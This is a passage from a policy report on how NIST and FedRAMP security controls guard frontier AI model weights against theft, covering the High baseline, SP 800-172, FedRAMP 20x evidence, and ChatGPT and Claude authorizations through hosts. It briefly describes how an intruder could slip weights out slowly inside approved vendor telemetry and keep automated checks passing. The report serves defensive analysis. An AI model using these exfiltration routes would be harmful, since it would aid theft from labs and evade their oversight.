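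Once the code was running inside the lab, the High baseline would have some advantages over Moderate. Class D includes SC-3, which separates security functions from everything else, and SC-7(21), which isolates the components that support missions or business functions the organization selects. If the lab selected its weight storage and let only the inference servers connect to it, the intruder would have another barrier to cross. But management software often has administrator rights on those servers.

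The service could also take the weights out slowly. Management software often sends reports to its maker over a connection the lab has approved, and an intruder could hide stolen data in them. At 1 megabit per second, sending a terabyte would take about three months. FedRAMP's current baselines include SI-4(18), which requires analysis of outbound traffic for covert exfiltration, so the lab might notice the theft. But the leak would be small, hidden in traffic the lab expects, and sent by people who had probably studied its defenses.

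These judgments are based on the wording of the controls, and a particular lab could do much better by filling in every blank strictly and adding controls that the baseline omits. But the High baseline gives an outsider no way to tell such a lab from one that did the minimum.

### What NIST assumed about attackers

The gaps against insiders and states are deliberate. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), also known as SP 800-53B, assigns controls to the Low, Moderate and High baselines and lists several assumptions that the baselines do not address. Among these are that insider threats and advanced persistent threats exist within organizations, and that some information needs specialized protection because of laws, regulations or policies. An advanced persistent threat is a skilled, well-funded attacker, typically a state service, that pursues a target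 over a long period.

NIST writes that an organization will probably need additional controls from SP 800-53 if any of these assumptions applies. A frontier lab has to assume that at least the first two apply, so by NIST's account the High baseline is a starting point for such a lab and is probably insufficient by itself. This is still NIST's position, because the August 2025 update to the catalogue did not change the baselines (NIST, 2025).

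The baselines do offer some protection against insiders and states. Even the Low baseline includes training staff to recognize the signs of an insider threat, and several High controls would make a spy's work somewhat harder. But NIST says it did not choose the controls expecting these attackers to be inside already.

A High rating doesn't show that secrecy was the main concern. Under the federal rules, a system is rated High if any one of confidentiality, integrity and availability is rated High. An emergency service's system might be rated High because an outage could cost lives, even if it held nothing secret. Every High system starts with the same list of controls, because NIST doesn't sort them by these three goals. It leaves them unsorted because a failure in one goal usually leads to a failure in another.

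NIST expects organizations to adjust that list, a process it calls tailoring. They may not remove controls arbitrarily and must record their reasons for removing any. They can also add controls or apply a prepared set of adjustments called an overlay.

US intelligence agencies have already written an overlay for insider threats, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019). It predates the current revision of SP 800-53 but illustrates the approach. It starts from a system rated Low on all three goals and specifies controls for every system regardless of its rating, including some that NIST normally reserves for Moderate or High. It also covers the wider organization and the insider threat program's own systems. A lab could use the same method to add protections for weights, even on machines that agencies never use.

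### What SP 800-172 adds

SP 800-172 is NIST's main set of requirements for systems expected to face an advanced persistent threat. It supplements SP 800-171 and covers controlled unclassified information that relates to a critical program or an especially valuable asset. NIST released the final version of the third revision on May 13, 2026.

The final draft had about a hundred requirements. Ross and Pillitteri (2025), in *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*, organized them around three aims: making a system hard to break into, limiting the damage when someone does, and keeping the organization working during an attack. They assumed that a capable attacker might get past the best defenses, and several of their requirements address weaknesses in the three attempts above:

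- Dual authorization requires two people to approve the sensitive actions that the organization specifies. A lab could include exporting the weights.
- Threat hunting means searching for intruders who have not set off an alarm, which would help against the poisoned update.
- Decoys are components that exist only to attract attackers. A lab could plant a fake model and investigate anyone who opened it.
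- Tainting means hiding something in information that alerts the owner if it leaves the system.
- Provenance requires records of where components came from, which FedRAMP omits from all its classes.

These measures are much closer to what a lab would want for defending against a state. But they have blanks too, and the draft's list of requirements has no limit on outbound volume. SP 800-172 also applies only when an agency writes it into a contract or another agreement, and agencies can choose individual requirements. Pillitteri and Ross (2026) write in the final version, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*, that agencies are not expected to select all of them. A lab that said it met "SP 800-172 requirements" would therefore need to say which ones, and on which systems.

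### The case for the baseline, and RAND's alternative

The best argument for the High baseline is its breadth. The 38 ways of getting at weights that RAND lists include physical break-ins and bribery as well as hacking. A thief needs only one way in, and a lab that concentrated on its cleverest adversary could easily neglect a mundane one, such as a discarded disk that still holds a training checkpoint. The baseline covers the disposal of equipment, along with backups, visitors, repairs, and the accounts of people who leave.

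An assessor can also check whether a lab meets these controls, which isn't possible with a promise to "take security seriously". CA-2, the control on assessments, requires the assessment to determine how far the safeguards are implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. CA-8 requires penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in, and SC-7(10) requires exfiltration tests.

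The third advantage is a common language. A government buyer could cite an SP 800-53 control number to require dual authorization for every export of the weights, and the lab, its cloud provider and the assessor would all understand the requirement. SP 800-172 draws on the same catalogue of controls.

RAND's own recommendations start from the weights, however, and so they specify things that the baseline leaves open.

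| RAND's measure | Closest controls | What the baseline leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Keep copies on a few monitored systems | CM-8, CM-12 | Whether to track the weights, and how many copies to allow |
| Reduce the number of people with access | AC-6 | How many people need it |
| Let people use the model without exposing the weights | AC-4, SC-7 | Whether to build such an interface |
| Limit outbound data with hardware | SC-7(10) | Whether to have a limit |
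| Encrypt weights while the model runs | SC-8, SC-28 | Everything beyond transmission and storage |
| Run an insider threat program | PS-3, AU-6, SI-4 | What to look for in whom |
| Try regularly to smuggle information out | SC-7(10), CA-8 | How often to try, and with what |

The measure on copies shows how a general control can miss the weights. CM-12 requires an organization to document where certain information is, which components process and store it, and who has access. If a lab applied this to its weights, it would have the inventory that RAND wants. But the lab specifies which information the control covers, and FedRAMP's guidance for CM-12 refers providers to the scope rules, which are about federal customer data, so a provider could follow that guidance and never count its copies of the weights.

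Encryption during use is a larger gap, because the baseline has no close equivalent. A lab could satisfy the High controls on stored and transmitted information while keeping its weights unencrypted in memory. RAND recommends confidential computing, in which special hardware keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the processor. This would make it much harder for a cloud administrator or an intruder on the server to read the weights while the model is answering questions.

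Several measures on RAND's list are expensive or slow down research, and RAND's own SL4 includes High-level controls, which suggests that the list works best alongside the baseline rather than as a replacement for it. A sensible lab would use the baseline for general security and add specific requirements for the weights. Federal accreditation covers only the baseline, so outsiders can't use it to check whether a lab meets the added requirements.

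### NIST's overlays for AI systems

NIST is developing overlays that could connect the SP 800-53 High baseline to the theft of model weights. The project began in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. NIST renamed it on October 20, 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the new title does not mean that the overlays are only for superhuman models.

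NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists "model weights and configuration settings", along with training and test data, among the components that the overlays will address. It proposes five use cases: adapting and using generative models, using and fine-tuning predictive models, running a single AI agent, running several agents together, and developing AI systems.

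The last of these, for AI developers, matters most for weight theft, since the other four mainly concern organizations that use AI. NIST plans to map SP 800-53 controls to the model artifacts that an earlier NIST publication identified as critical for security. Such an overlay could fill in blanks in the High baseline, for example by naming the weights as the information that SC-28 and CM-12 must cover.

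NIST has so far published little that can be used. It originally aimed to publish its first draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it issued *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, an annotated outline for discussion ahead of that draft. The outline contains proposed content for a general overview and for the predictive AI overlay. It was still the latest document on the project's page in December.

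The finished overlays will also be optional, since NIST has said that organizations may use as many or as few of the suggestions as apply to them. An agency could require the developer overlay in a contract, or FedRAMP could add parts of it to a certification class, but FedRAMP would then have to extend its assessment beyond federal customer data. Until NIST publishes the developer overlay, a lab that wants to use the catalogue to protect its weights has to choose the extra controls and set the values they leave open itself.

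## ChatGPT under FedRAMP 20x: automated evidence and priority for AI services

On the 20x route, a provider shows measured results for a few dozen security outcomes and keeps measuring after FedRAMP certifies it. Agencies could learn more about how well model weights are protected from this route than from the older one. Automated checks can show who has access to a file today, and FedRAMP designed 20x so that providers could certify their ordinary commercial service, which holds many copies of the weights. ChatGPT is a good test of both ideas because it was the first product on FedRAMP's priority list for AI services.

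### How ChatGPT reached the Marketplace

In early 2025, agencies mostly got OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through other companies' approved platforms. FedScoop's *Could a FedRAMP rehaul usher in the US government’s AI age?* reported in spring 2025 that none of the prominent generative AI startups was listed in the FedRAMP Marketplace. A company needed an agency sponsor, which could take years to find, and the process sometimes cost millions of dollars. Staff at USAID, the foreign aid agency, had discussed sponsoring OpenAI before the government effectively closed it.

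The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, announced 20x on March 24, 2025. A month later, FedRAMP (2025) described the idea as "security over compliance." 20x began with a pilot at the Low level that required no agency sponsor, and FedRAMP granted the first approvals in late July.

On August 18, FedRAMP opened a priority route for AI services, which GSA attributed to a recommendation from the FedRAMP Board and the council of federal chief information officers. The route was for conversational AI that federal workers would use routinely. FedRAMP (2025) set five conditions for entry:

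- The service has business features such as single sign-on and role-based access control.
- The provider guarantees to keep customers' data separate, and nothing a model learns from training on a customer's data leaves that customer's environment without permission.
- At least five large agencies want the service, or the council recommends it.
- Agencies can buy it through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a standing government purchasing program.
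- The provider can meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance.

The second condition protects the weights of a model fine-tuned on an agency's data, because those weights may reveal something about the agency. But none of the conditions concerns theft of the underlying general model, which is what a rival or a foreign state would most want.

Providers with priority got extra help from FedRAMP before and after approval and could submit outside the normal window, but they still had to meet the pilot's initial submission requirements. FedRAMP added ChatGPT Enterprise to the priority list on September 2, with a plan to complete 20x Low by early November. The search company Perplexity became the second entry that month (Nazzaro, 2025, *Perplexity becomes second AI platform cleared for FedRAMP prioritization*).

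Because of the government shutdown, FedRAMP could not meet providers between October 1 and November 13. FedRAMP's *The Work Continues* (2025) moved every phase of 20x back by about three months. The Moderate pilot ran from November 18 to the end of March 2026 and was open to AI services on the priority list. According to FedRAMP (2026), 14 submissions qualified, and the first approvals came on March 6.

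OpenAI announced its Moderate authorization on April 27, but FedRAMP lists the service as certified "as of 1/9/2026" and as Class C, the successor to Moderate. If FedRAMP's account of the pilot is right, nobody had a Moderate approval before March, so January 9 can't be the date of ChatGPT's. The most likely explanation is that FedRAMP approved ChatGPT at the Low level in January, two months later than planned, and afterwards changed the class on the listing without changing the date. FedRAMP doesn't explain the date, so this is an inference. If it is correct, the Moderate approval came between March 6 and April 27.

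The service offered GPT-5.5 at the time of the announcement. Kelley (2026) reported on August 4, in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, that agencies could also use the GPT-5.6 models through it. Each new model adds another set of weights to the certified servers.

### How a provider produces 20x evidence

A 20x provider first decides which systems to include. The pilot used the scope rule that FedRAMP later put into its 2026 rulebook, so OpenAI had to include whatever was likely to handle or affect federal customer data.

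The provider then works through the Key Security Indicators. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46 of them under ten themes, such as identity, supply chain and recovery. Each describes an outcome in about a sentence, and nearly all are followed by a list of related SP 800-53 controls. One is that the provider logs and monitors changes to the service. FedRAMP doesn't say which tool to use or how many unlogged changes would count as a failure.

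Under the pilot edition of FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators*, the provider had to record the automated process that validates each indicator, how often that process runs, and any manual checks. It could also explain why automation didn't apply. FedRAMP calls the repeated checking persistent validation. For example, a script might read every server's settings each night, compare them with the intended settings, and raise an alert if they differ.

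Much of the resulting evidence is machine-readable, so an agency's software can process it. The current rules require structured data files, and FedRAMP wants the provider to have verified and validated the initial package within the previous seven days. The provider is responsible for the package's accuracy even if an assessor or an outside tool supplied part of it.

The independent assessor has a narrower job than under the older Rev5 route. FedRAMP's *Phase 2 Pilot Assessment*, which covers the Moderate pilot, told assessors to establish whether the provider's information was accurate, made sense and was generally complete. They had to ask whether an automated check would fail when it should, and whether anyone had tested or observed this. They also checked the inventories and looked for obvious gaps. FedRAMP did not want them to judge the provider's security decisions or recommend approval.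 It made those judgments itself, and its director signed each authorization.

That gives FedRAMP a larger part than it has in a Rev5 agency certification, where it described its role as a completeness check. AI services on the priority list could ask FedRAMP to do the whole assessment. OpenAI mentions "assessment materials" and "review cycles" in its announcement but doesn't say who did the assessment.

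After approval, the checks continue, and the provider sends its government customers significant-change notices about major changes instead of waiting for each customer to approve them. OpenAI says it will use this process to add features. If it adds models the same way, a new set of weights could enter the certified service without a fresh assessment of the whole service. This is sensible for a company that releases models every few months, but an agency that cared about the weights would have to read the notices closely.

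### What the indicators could reveal about stored weights

Suppose that OpenAI keeps the weights for its government service in a storage bucket, a container for files on a cloud platform, and that the bucket is in scope. Three of the indicators directly concern theft of the weights. The checks below are examples of what a provider might do, because OpenAI's actual evidence is in a portal for agencies.

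**Securing Information** requires that "information is encrypted or otherwise secured from unwanted access or modification." A provider could meet it with an hourly script that checks every storage bucket and reports a failure if any is unencrypted or public. FedRAMP limits some other indicators to federal customer data but not this one, so it should cover model weights. A passing result would be good evidence that a stranger couldn't download the weights from a misconfigured bucket. It would be little evidence that they are protected from an engineer whose account can decrypt them, or that the copy in a server's memory is protected while the model is running.

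**Restricting Network Traffic** requires the provider to keep reviewing whether its machines are configured to limit traffic in and out. A script could compare each server's firewall rules with a list of approved destinations. An agency might learn from the results that the inference servers can't connect to arbitrary addresses, which would block the simplest way of getting the weights out. In October 2026, FedRAMP added SC-7(10), the control on preventing exfiltration, to the related controls for this indicator. That makes the connection to theft clearer, but the indicator still concerns configuration. A server allowed to send data to an approved storage service could pass regardless of how much it sends.

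The Ensuring Least Privilege requirement could show the most about how well a lab protects its weights. It limits each user or device to the resources they need. A provider could generate a daily list of every account that can read each storage bucket, and an agency could use it to see whether 12 or 400 people can copy the weights, which is among the most useful facts an outsider could have.

But the provider might report a percentage instead. If 399 of its 400 buckets pass, its score is 99.75%, which looks excellent even if the bucket that failed contains the weights.

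The automated inventory that 20x requires could also help. It should list every information resource in scope, including the bucket that holds the weights, and it could reveal a forgotten copy of them. But FedRAMP doesn't ask the provider to label which resources hold weights, so a reviewer might see only a long list of storage names.

Agencies could therefore use 20x evidence to answer several questions about weight theft better than they could with a written plan, provided that somebody asks those questions. FedRAMP could require providers to tag the weights in their inventories and report who can read them, which would probably take a lab little extra work once it had built the system. For now, an agency sees this information only if the provider designed its checks to include it.

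### Is the certified ChatGPT the commercial one?

The second possible advantage of 20x is coverage of the commercial copies of the weights. This depends on how the lab built the service, and OpenAI has published enough information to partly test it.

Most of the evidence suggests that the government version of ChatGPT is separate from the commercial one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, a help page, describes the certified products as "versions of" the commercial ones. Government software must send its requests to gov.api.openai.com. A company can't convert an existing ChatGPT Enterprise workspace, although OpenAI can move its users and conversations to a new one. The government version also has fewer features. For example, its web search uses stored pages instead of the live web, and older models are unavailable. In its April announcement, OpenAI refers to "our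 FedRAMP environment" and to FedRAMP "backend infrastructure."

Some evidence, however, suggests that the government and commercial versions may be one system with different settings. OpenAI calls ChatGPT for FedRAMP "a configuration of ChatGPT Enterprise," and it can convert an existing API account to the government version. The latest models are available in both versions, and OpenAI wants the features to match as closely as possible over time.

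These descriptions settle the question only for the parts that customers see. The special address could lead to a separate group of inference servers with their own copies of the weights, or to a gateway that checks the request and passes it to the same servers that commercial customers use. In the second case, the certification would also cover the commercial copies.

A separate group of servers seems more likely. OpenAI says it operates the FedRAMP products with "additional access restrictions and feature controls" compared with standard ChatGPT Enterprise environments. Applying stricter staff access rules to government requests would be awkward, though not impossible, if the same machines also served everyone else. The restrictions help protect the government copies of the weights, but the commercial copies may not have the same protection.

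The first three phases of 20x were also limited to services hosted on infrastructure or platforms that already had a Rev5 certification, according to FedRAMP's *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D*, a September 2026 proposal. If OpenAI serves some commercial customers from data centers without that certification, the copies of the weights there are probably outside the certified service. Its training clusters and research machines would mostly be outside it under either design.

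Agencies can also get OpenAI's models through Amazon's GovCloud, where OpenAI lists the models and its coding tool at FedRAMP High and at the defense level IL5. Another option is ChatGPT Gov, which an agency installs in its own Microsoft Azure environment and runs on models hosted there. So 20x has added a certified place where weights are stored without replacing the others.

FedRAMP reports that since November 2, its Marketplace has had a tab for each product that lists the outside services within the product's scope, whether they are certified, and how the provider uses them. This may soon let outsiders see which cloud company's machines hold the government copies, but it wouldn't show whether commercial customers share those machines.

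### The case for 20x and its weaknesses

Speed is the easiest benefit to demonstrate. By mid-2024, FedRAMP had authorized fewer than 350 services in ten years and had more than 75 waiting for review (FedRAMP, 2025). ChatGPT went from the priority list to a Moderate announcement in just under eight months, including a six-week government shutdown. Speed helps weight security only indirectly, because a lab that can get its own certification quickly has less reason to place its weights with several partners, although OpenAI has done both.

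Live evidence matters more than an annual assessment. An assessment can find a storage bucket properly locked in January and miss an engineer opening it to the whole company in March, which a nightly check should catch by the next morning. An automated check can also look at every bucket, while a person with limited time might examine only a few. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* concluded from the program's first pilot that indicators could show a service's security in "near real time" while improving confidence in it. It also found that providers had to involve their engineers heavily, which is encouraging because engineers can fix what a check finds.

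The first weakness is that FedRAMP has few people to review the evidence. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *FedRAMP Unveils Next Phase of Modernization* put its staff at 28, down from more than 80. During the Low pilot, FedRAMP received 26 complete packages and finished reviewing only 13, partly because demand was higher than it expected. The packages ranged from extremely good to "terribly confusing." Machine-readable data should make reviews faster, but someone still has to judge whether a provider chose sensible things to measure.

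Assessors could make up for thin staffing, but the pilots required less independence of them and gave them unclear instructions. For the Moderate pilot, FedRAMP waived several of its usual requirements, allowing assessment teams of fewer than three people and assessors who had consulted for the provider in the previous two years. FedRAMP's review of that pilot found that assessors valued the collaboration but didn't know how deep or broad their testing needed to be. These compromises were reasonable for an experiment, but they are harder to defend when a company advertises the result to agencies as a finished authorization, as OpenAI did.

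FedRAMP has since tightened its rules and now wants assessment summaries to explain what the assessor examined, how, and where the implementation failed. From January 1, 2027, providers must include every indicator in an annual independent assessment, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026). These changes should make later 20x certifications better evidence than the pilot ones, though FedRAMP says that checking most of its rules should be "quick and simple."

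The more serious problem is that providers choose their own measures. FedRAMP sees this as a strength and says it frees security teams from "the tyranny of checkbox compliance." A lab's engineers probably do know better than FedRAMP how someone might steal from them. But a lab also has an incentive to choose measures it can pass, and an automated check shows only that the lab meets the standard it chose. If the approved list allows every researcher to read the weights, a nightly check against that list will pass even though access is broad.

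Automated checks also work better against some attackers than others. They are good at finding mistakes that criminals often exploit, such as an open storage bucket or an account that should have been closed. They offer much less protection against an insider with legitimate access. A state intelligence service that had taken over the monitoring software could keep the checks passing. None of the 46 indicators requires a provider to simulate such an attack, although several are related to controls that deal with insiders or covert exfiltration.

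Persistent validation also doesn't change what a provider must disclose. The duty to report an incident still depends on the effect on agency data, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that under the 2026 rules providers no longer have to report a "potential" loss of confidentiality. A provider could therefore leave a theft of weights unreported if it didn't affect agency data, even if automated checks had detected it.

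### Where 20x stood in late 2026

Perplexity received the first full Class C certification under 20x in October 2026. It had earlier held a Class B (Low) listing dated February 1, according to FedRAMP's *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform*. OpenAI's certification doesn't count as full because it came from the pilot, before the Consolidated Rules. Since October 21, the Marketplace has labeled pilot certifications so that buyers can distinguish them from full ones. The table shows where four AI companies stood in early November, based mainly on Will's reporting.

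| Company and product | 20x certification | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform | Full, with a status date of October 28 | C |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform | Pilot | C |
| Google's Gemini for Government | Pilot | B |
| Anthropic | None yet; it had begun the process | None yet |

Anthropic was one of nearly 100 applicants at that stage, so its Marketplace entry is evidence of intent, not of any finding about its security. Google's lower class doesn't mean Gemini's weights are less secure than ChatGPT's.

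Nobody had a Class D certification under 20x. FedRAMP expects Class D to provide more assurance than the Rev5 version and has proposed new indicators for it, including a group on foreign ownership, control or influence that might be relevant to espionage. But FedRAMP still defines the purpose of the class by the catastrophic harm that a threat to federal customer data could cause, so the weights would remain a secondary concern.

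FedRAMP planned to run a pilot for at most ten Class D providers and finish it in March 2027. To apply, a provider needed a full Class C certification before December 1, 2026, and a place on the AI priority list didn't meet that requirement. OpenAI's pilot certification therefore wasn't enough by itself to qualify. The detailed requirements were still proposals when comments closed on November 19, according to *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Is Open*, a post by the compliance firm Lazarus Alliance.

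Companies that run their own physical infrastructure could not get certified through 20x at any class. This may matter more as AI developers build their own data centers, because a certification that excludes those buildings doesn't cover the weights stored in them. FedRAMP plans to publish draft rules for such providers in February 2027 and wants to rely where possible on commercial certifications their data centers already hold. If it does, the protection of those weights against someone who walks in and removes a disk will depend largely on what the commercial auditors checked.

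## Claude through Amazon, Google and Palantir: authorizations held by the host

In November 2026 Anthropic had no FedRAMP certification of its own, while OpenAI had a pilot one. Federal agencies could still use Anthropic's Claude models at FedRAMP High, a level above ChatGPT's, because Amazon, Google and the data-analysis company Palantir offered them on platforms that FedRAMP had certified. In April 2025, Wilkinson described two strategies for AI companies, getting their own FedRAMP authorization or relying on a partner's. Anthropic was interested in the first but was pursuing the second.

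### Which Claude products have FedRAMP High

Anthropic's *Claude for government* gives the status of each product. The table shows where they stood on November 25, 2026.

| Product | FedRAMP High? | Whose certified environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock (GovCloud) | Yes | Amazon's |
| Claude on Google's Vertex AI, with Assured Workloads | Yes | Google's |
| Claude for Government | Yes | Palantir's |
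| Claude Enterprise | No | None |
| Claude API, direct from Anthropic | No | None |
| Claude Platform on AWS | No | None |

Claude Platform on AWS, in the last row, is Anthropic's own API billed through Amazon. Anthropic warns that buying a product on Amazon's marketplace "doesn't change a product's authorization."

Google also sells Claude in two versions. The "Google managed" version processes data inside Google's boundary, and the "Anthropic managed" version gives customers Anthropic's own platform features with a Google login and bill. According to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*, the Anthropic-managed version also runs on Google's cloud. It is presumably not certified, since Anthropic's own API isn't. Google's data centers could therefore hold two copies of the same weights, with only one inside a certified service.

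Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, counts as FedRAMP High only when it calls a model in a suitable government region. Anthropic was also seeking a Moderate certification for Claude Enterprise through FedRAMP 20x, but had no confirmed date.

### Models as "software components"

Anthropic explains that FedRAMP certifies cloud services, and that "AI models are software components, not cloud services." Google Cloud takes the same view of the models it hosts.

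The host's authorization covers Claude's weights on a certified inference server as part of its service, but it does not cover the copies on Anthropic's research machines.

The companies' announcements make it harder to see that the host holds the authorizations. In *Claude on Google Cloud's Vertex AI* (2025), Anthropic announced that its models "are now authorized" for FedRAMP High workloads, which a reader could easily take as a finding about Anthropic. AWS's *Accelerating government innovation* is clearer that the approval was Amazon's, since it describes Amazon as the first cloud provider to achieve the authorizations for Claude and for Meta's Llama models. The security benefits it describes are for agencies and their data.

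### How Claude inherits a certification

Palantir's FedStart program enables inheritance by letting other companies run their applications on a platform that FedRAMP has already certified. In a brochure, Palantir (2023) promised that FedStart "meets every control for FedRAMP and IL5," including encryption, scanning, boundary protection and incident response.

Palantir also relies on another company's platform. Wilkinson reported that Google Cloud would host the Claude application offered through FedStart. Palantir says in its documentation for Foundry, its data platform, that it shares responsibility for physical security, servers and networks with its infrastructure providers. If the same division applies to Claude for Government, Google secures the data centers, Palantir runs the platform, and Anthropic is responsible for its application.

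AWS authorizes each Claude model in GovCloud separately, so newer models can arrive late. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025), published on May 23, announced approval for Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1, Claude 3 Haiku, two Llama 3 models and several Bedrock features. When Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) appeared that June, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models were still only possible additions. Google's approval two months earlier had covered the whole Claude family, including 3.7 Sonnet.

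Adding a feature involves less. In July 2026, Anthropic brought Claude Code and Claude Cowork, a tool for office work, to Claude for Government. According to *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (2026), customers can get the formal change notification that FedRAMP requires and a summary of a penetration test of the new desktop application, both under a confidentiality agreement. The test summary is useful to an agency that will install the application on thousands of laptops, but it reveals little about how well the weights are protected, because they are on the servers that the application calls.

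An assessor doesn't repeat work already done on the platform. Second Front, which hosts Cohere's models, explains that the assessor won't retest the data center's fire suppression or how often the platform's owner installs patches. The assessor checks the application and its boundary, including whether the provider meets its responsibilities under the shared matrix. Wolters Kluwer (2026) calls it a "persistent misconception" that hosting software in a government cloud is enough to make it compliant, because the provider must still implement the application's own controls and get them authorized.

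Anthropic has to show an assessor even less for Bedrock and Vertex AI, where it supplies the model and the host runs the service. The host relies on Anthropic to deliver a model that nobody has tampered with, but an assessor could be satisfied of this without asking how many people at Anthropic can download the original weights.

The FedRAMP Marketplace lists Claude for Government under *Palantir Federal Cloud Service*, with Palantir Technologies as the provider. The service is Class D (High) under Rev5. Its status dates from November 19, 2024, about five months before Palantir and Anthropic announced that Claude would join FedStart, so that can't be when anyone assessed Claude there. The six authorizations and 23 reuses on the listing are for Palantir's service, so they don't show how many agencies have approved Claude.

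### Who holds the weights

Amazon describes its arrangement most clearly. A passage from its documentation, quoted on its question-and-answer site, AWS re:Post, describes an "escrow account" to which each AI developer uploads its models. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* says that Amazon now keeps a separate deployment account for each developer and that the developers can't access those accounts. So Anthropic gives Amazon a copy of the weights and, according to Amazon, Anthropic's staff can't access that copy once it is in the deployment account.

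Amazon presents Bedrock's limits on model makers' access as a way to keep customers' prompts from them, but the limits also help protect the weights. A disgruntled Anthropic researcher, or a criminal using that researcher's stolen login, couldn't download the Bedrock copy of Claude but could still try to steal the copies Anthropic keeps.

Amazon advertises "zero operator access" for Mantle, the Bedrock engine that partly determines whether Amazon's own staff can reach the weights. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* explains that Amazon left out the usual remote login tools, so no operator can sign in to the machines. The engine accepts only signed software updates. The parts that handle weights must also pass attestation, a cryptographic check that a machine is running the approved software.

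AWS promises that no operator can access customer data in Mantle, such as prompts and answers. But if nobody can sign in to a machine, nobody can sign in to copy the model weights from it either. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, AWS's security chief, Amy Herzog, credits Mantle with "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights."

This is limited evidence about the government copies of Claude, for two reasons. Mantle runs models, and the stored files it loads may have different protections. It is also unclear whether Claude runs on Mantle in GovCloud. Amazon brought Mantle there in April 2026 for models whose weights are public, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT OSS and NVIDIA Nemotron Models Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

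Google has published less on this point. According to Google Cloud's documentation, Google runs partner models such as Claude as a managed service behind its own endpoints. Google must therefore hold a working copy of the weights. Larbi and Nardini (2026), in *Claude at scale on Google Cloud*, write that Claude "inherits Google Cloud's full security posture," including FedRAMP High. They don't say who at Google or Anthropic can read the weights. The perimeter they describe for preventing data exfiltration is a tool for customers to put around their own resources.

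Larbi and Nardini also show that Google's global endpoint can send a request from a busy region in the United States to one in Europe. "Claude on Google Cloud" is therefore a set of copies in different places.

The arrangement with Palantir is the hardest to judge. Anthropic describes a dedicated government environment inside Palantir's boundary, with two-person approval required for "sensitive operations on Anthropic's side." This suggests that Anthropic's staff administer part of the service, but it doesn't show whether they can access the weights. The service might not create another copy of the weights, since an application on Palantir's platform could call the models in Bedrock or Vertex AI.

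Agencies can use OpenAI's models through Microsoft in much the same way. Precision Federal's guide to FedRAMP listed Azure OpenAI, which runs in Microsoft's government cloud, at FedRAMP High in April 2026, with a choice of models that lagged behind the commercial version. Microsoft holds that approval, which covers its own service. The main difference is that OpenAI also has a certification for a service it runs itself, so FedRAMP's process has covered at least some of OpenAI's own operations. Anthropic's equivalent services, Claude Enterprise and its API, have not been through that process.

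### The copies outside the certified services

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, as available on Bedrock, Vertex AI, Microsoft's Azure and its own service. Anthropic also had models that it used only internally, for research and producing training data. The High authorizations cover only the Palantir arrangement and the government parts of Amazon's and Google's services.

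The other copies may still be well protected. In the same report, Anthropic describes two protections that the High baseline doesn't require: limits on how fast data can leave sensitive environments, and a rule that a second employee must approve requests for access to weights.

However, the evidence for these measures is Anthropic's own description. Anthropic says it designed them to stop most attackers who aren't working for a state. It excludes state programs that specifically target the company, as well as "sophisticated insiders," meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. An agency official can't learn any of this from the "FedRAMP High" label next to Claude's name.

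### What happens when a lab adds a well-guarded copy

Strong security at the host may do little to reduce the lab's overall risk, as a calculation can illustrate. Suppose a lab has three copies of one model. The numbers are made up, and nobody has published real ones.

| Copy | Chance of theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Research machines | 10% |
| The lab's commercial service | 5% |
| A host's certified government service | 1% |

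If the risks are independent, the chance that all three copies stay safe is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 84.6 percent, so the chance that someone steals at least one is about 15.4 percent. Halving the risk on the lab's research machines would lower that to about 10.7 percent, while making the host's copy impossible to steal would lower it only to 14.5 percent.

Good security at the host still limits how much risk the extra copy adds. If the host were as careless as the research group and its copy also had a 10 percent risk, the total risk would be about 23 percent. But the host's security can't bring the total below the 14.5 percent that the lab had before it signed the contract.

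This reasoning fails if the host's copy is the least secure. If the first and third numbers were swapped, so that the research machines had a 1 percent risk and the host 10 percent, the total would still be 15.4 percent, but securing the host's copy completely would cut it to about 6 percent. A demanding review of the host would then be the most useful review. This could happen if a lab guards its own systems closely but sends its weights to a partner with poor security.

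It also fails if the risks are linked. One stolen administrator account might give access to all three copies, or the same spy might reach any of them. In the extreme case, every attack that succeeds against a stronger copy would also succeed against the research machines. The total would then be 10 percent, and even perfect security at the host would not lower it.

But links can also make a certification more valuable than the simple sum suggests. If preparing for the host's assessment led the lab to fix a release system that serves all three copies, and the fix halved each risk, the total would fall to about 7.8 percent. Such a fix is more plausible for Claude for Government, where Anthropic has to get an application through the assessment, than for Bedrock, where Amazon runs the service.

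A group that finds the government copy too difficult to steal may target the research machines instead, which would raise the 10 percent. The copies may also differ in value. In mid-2025 the Claude models approved in GovCloud were older than the ones Anthropic was selling commercially, so a thief would have had good reason to target other copies.

### Could the host guard the weights better than the lab?

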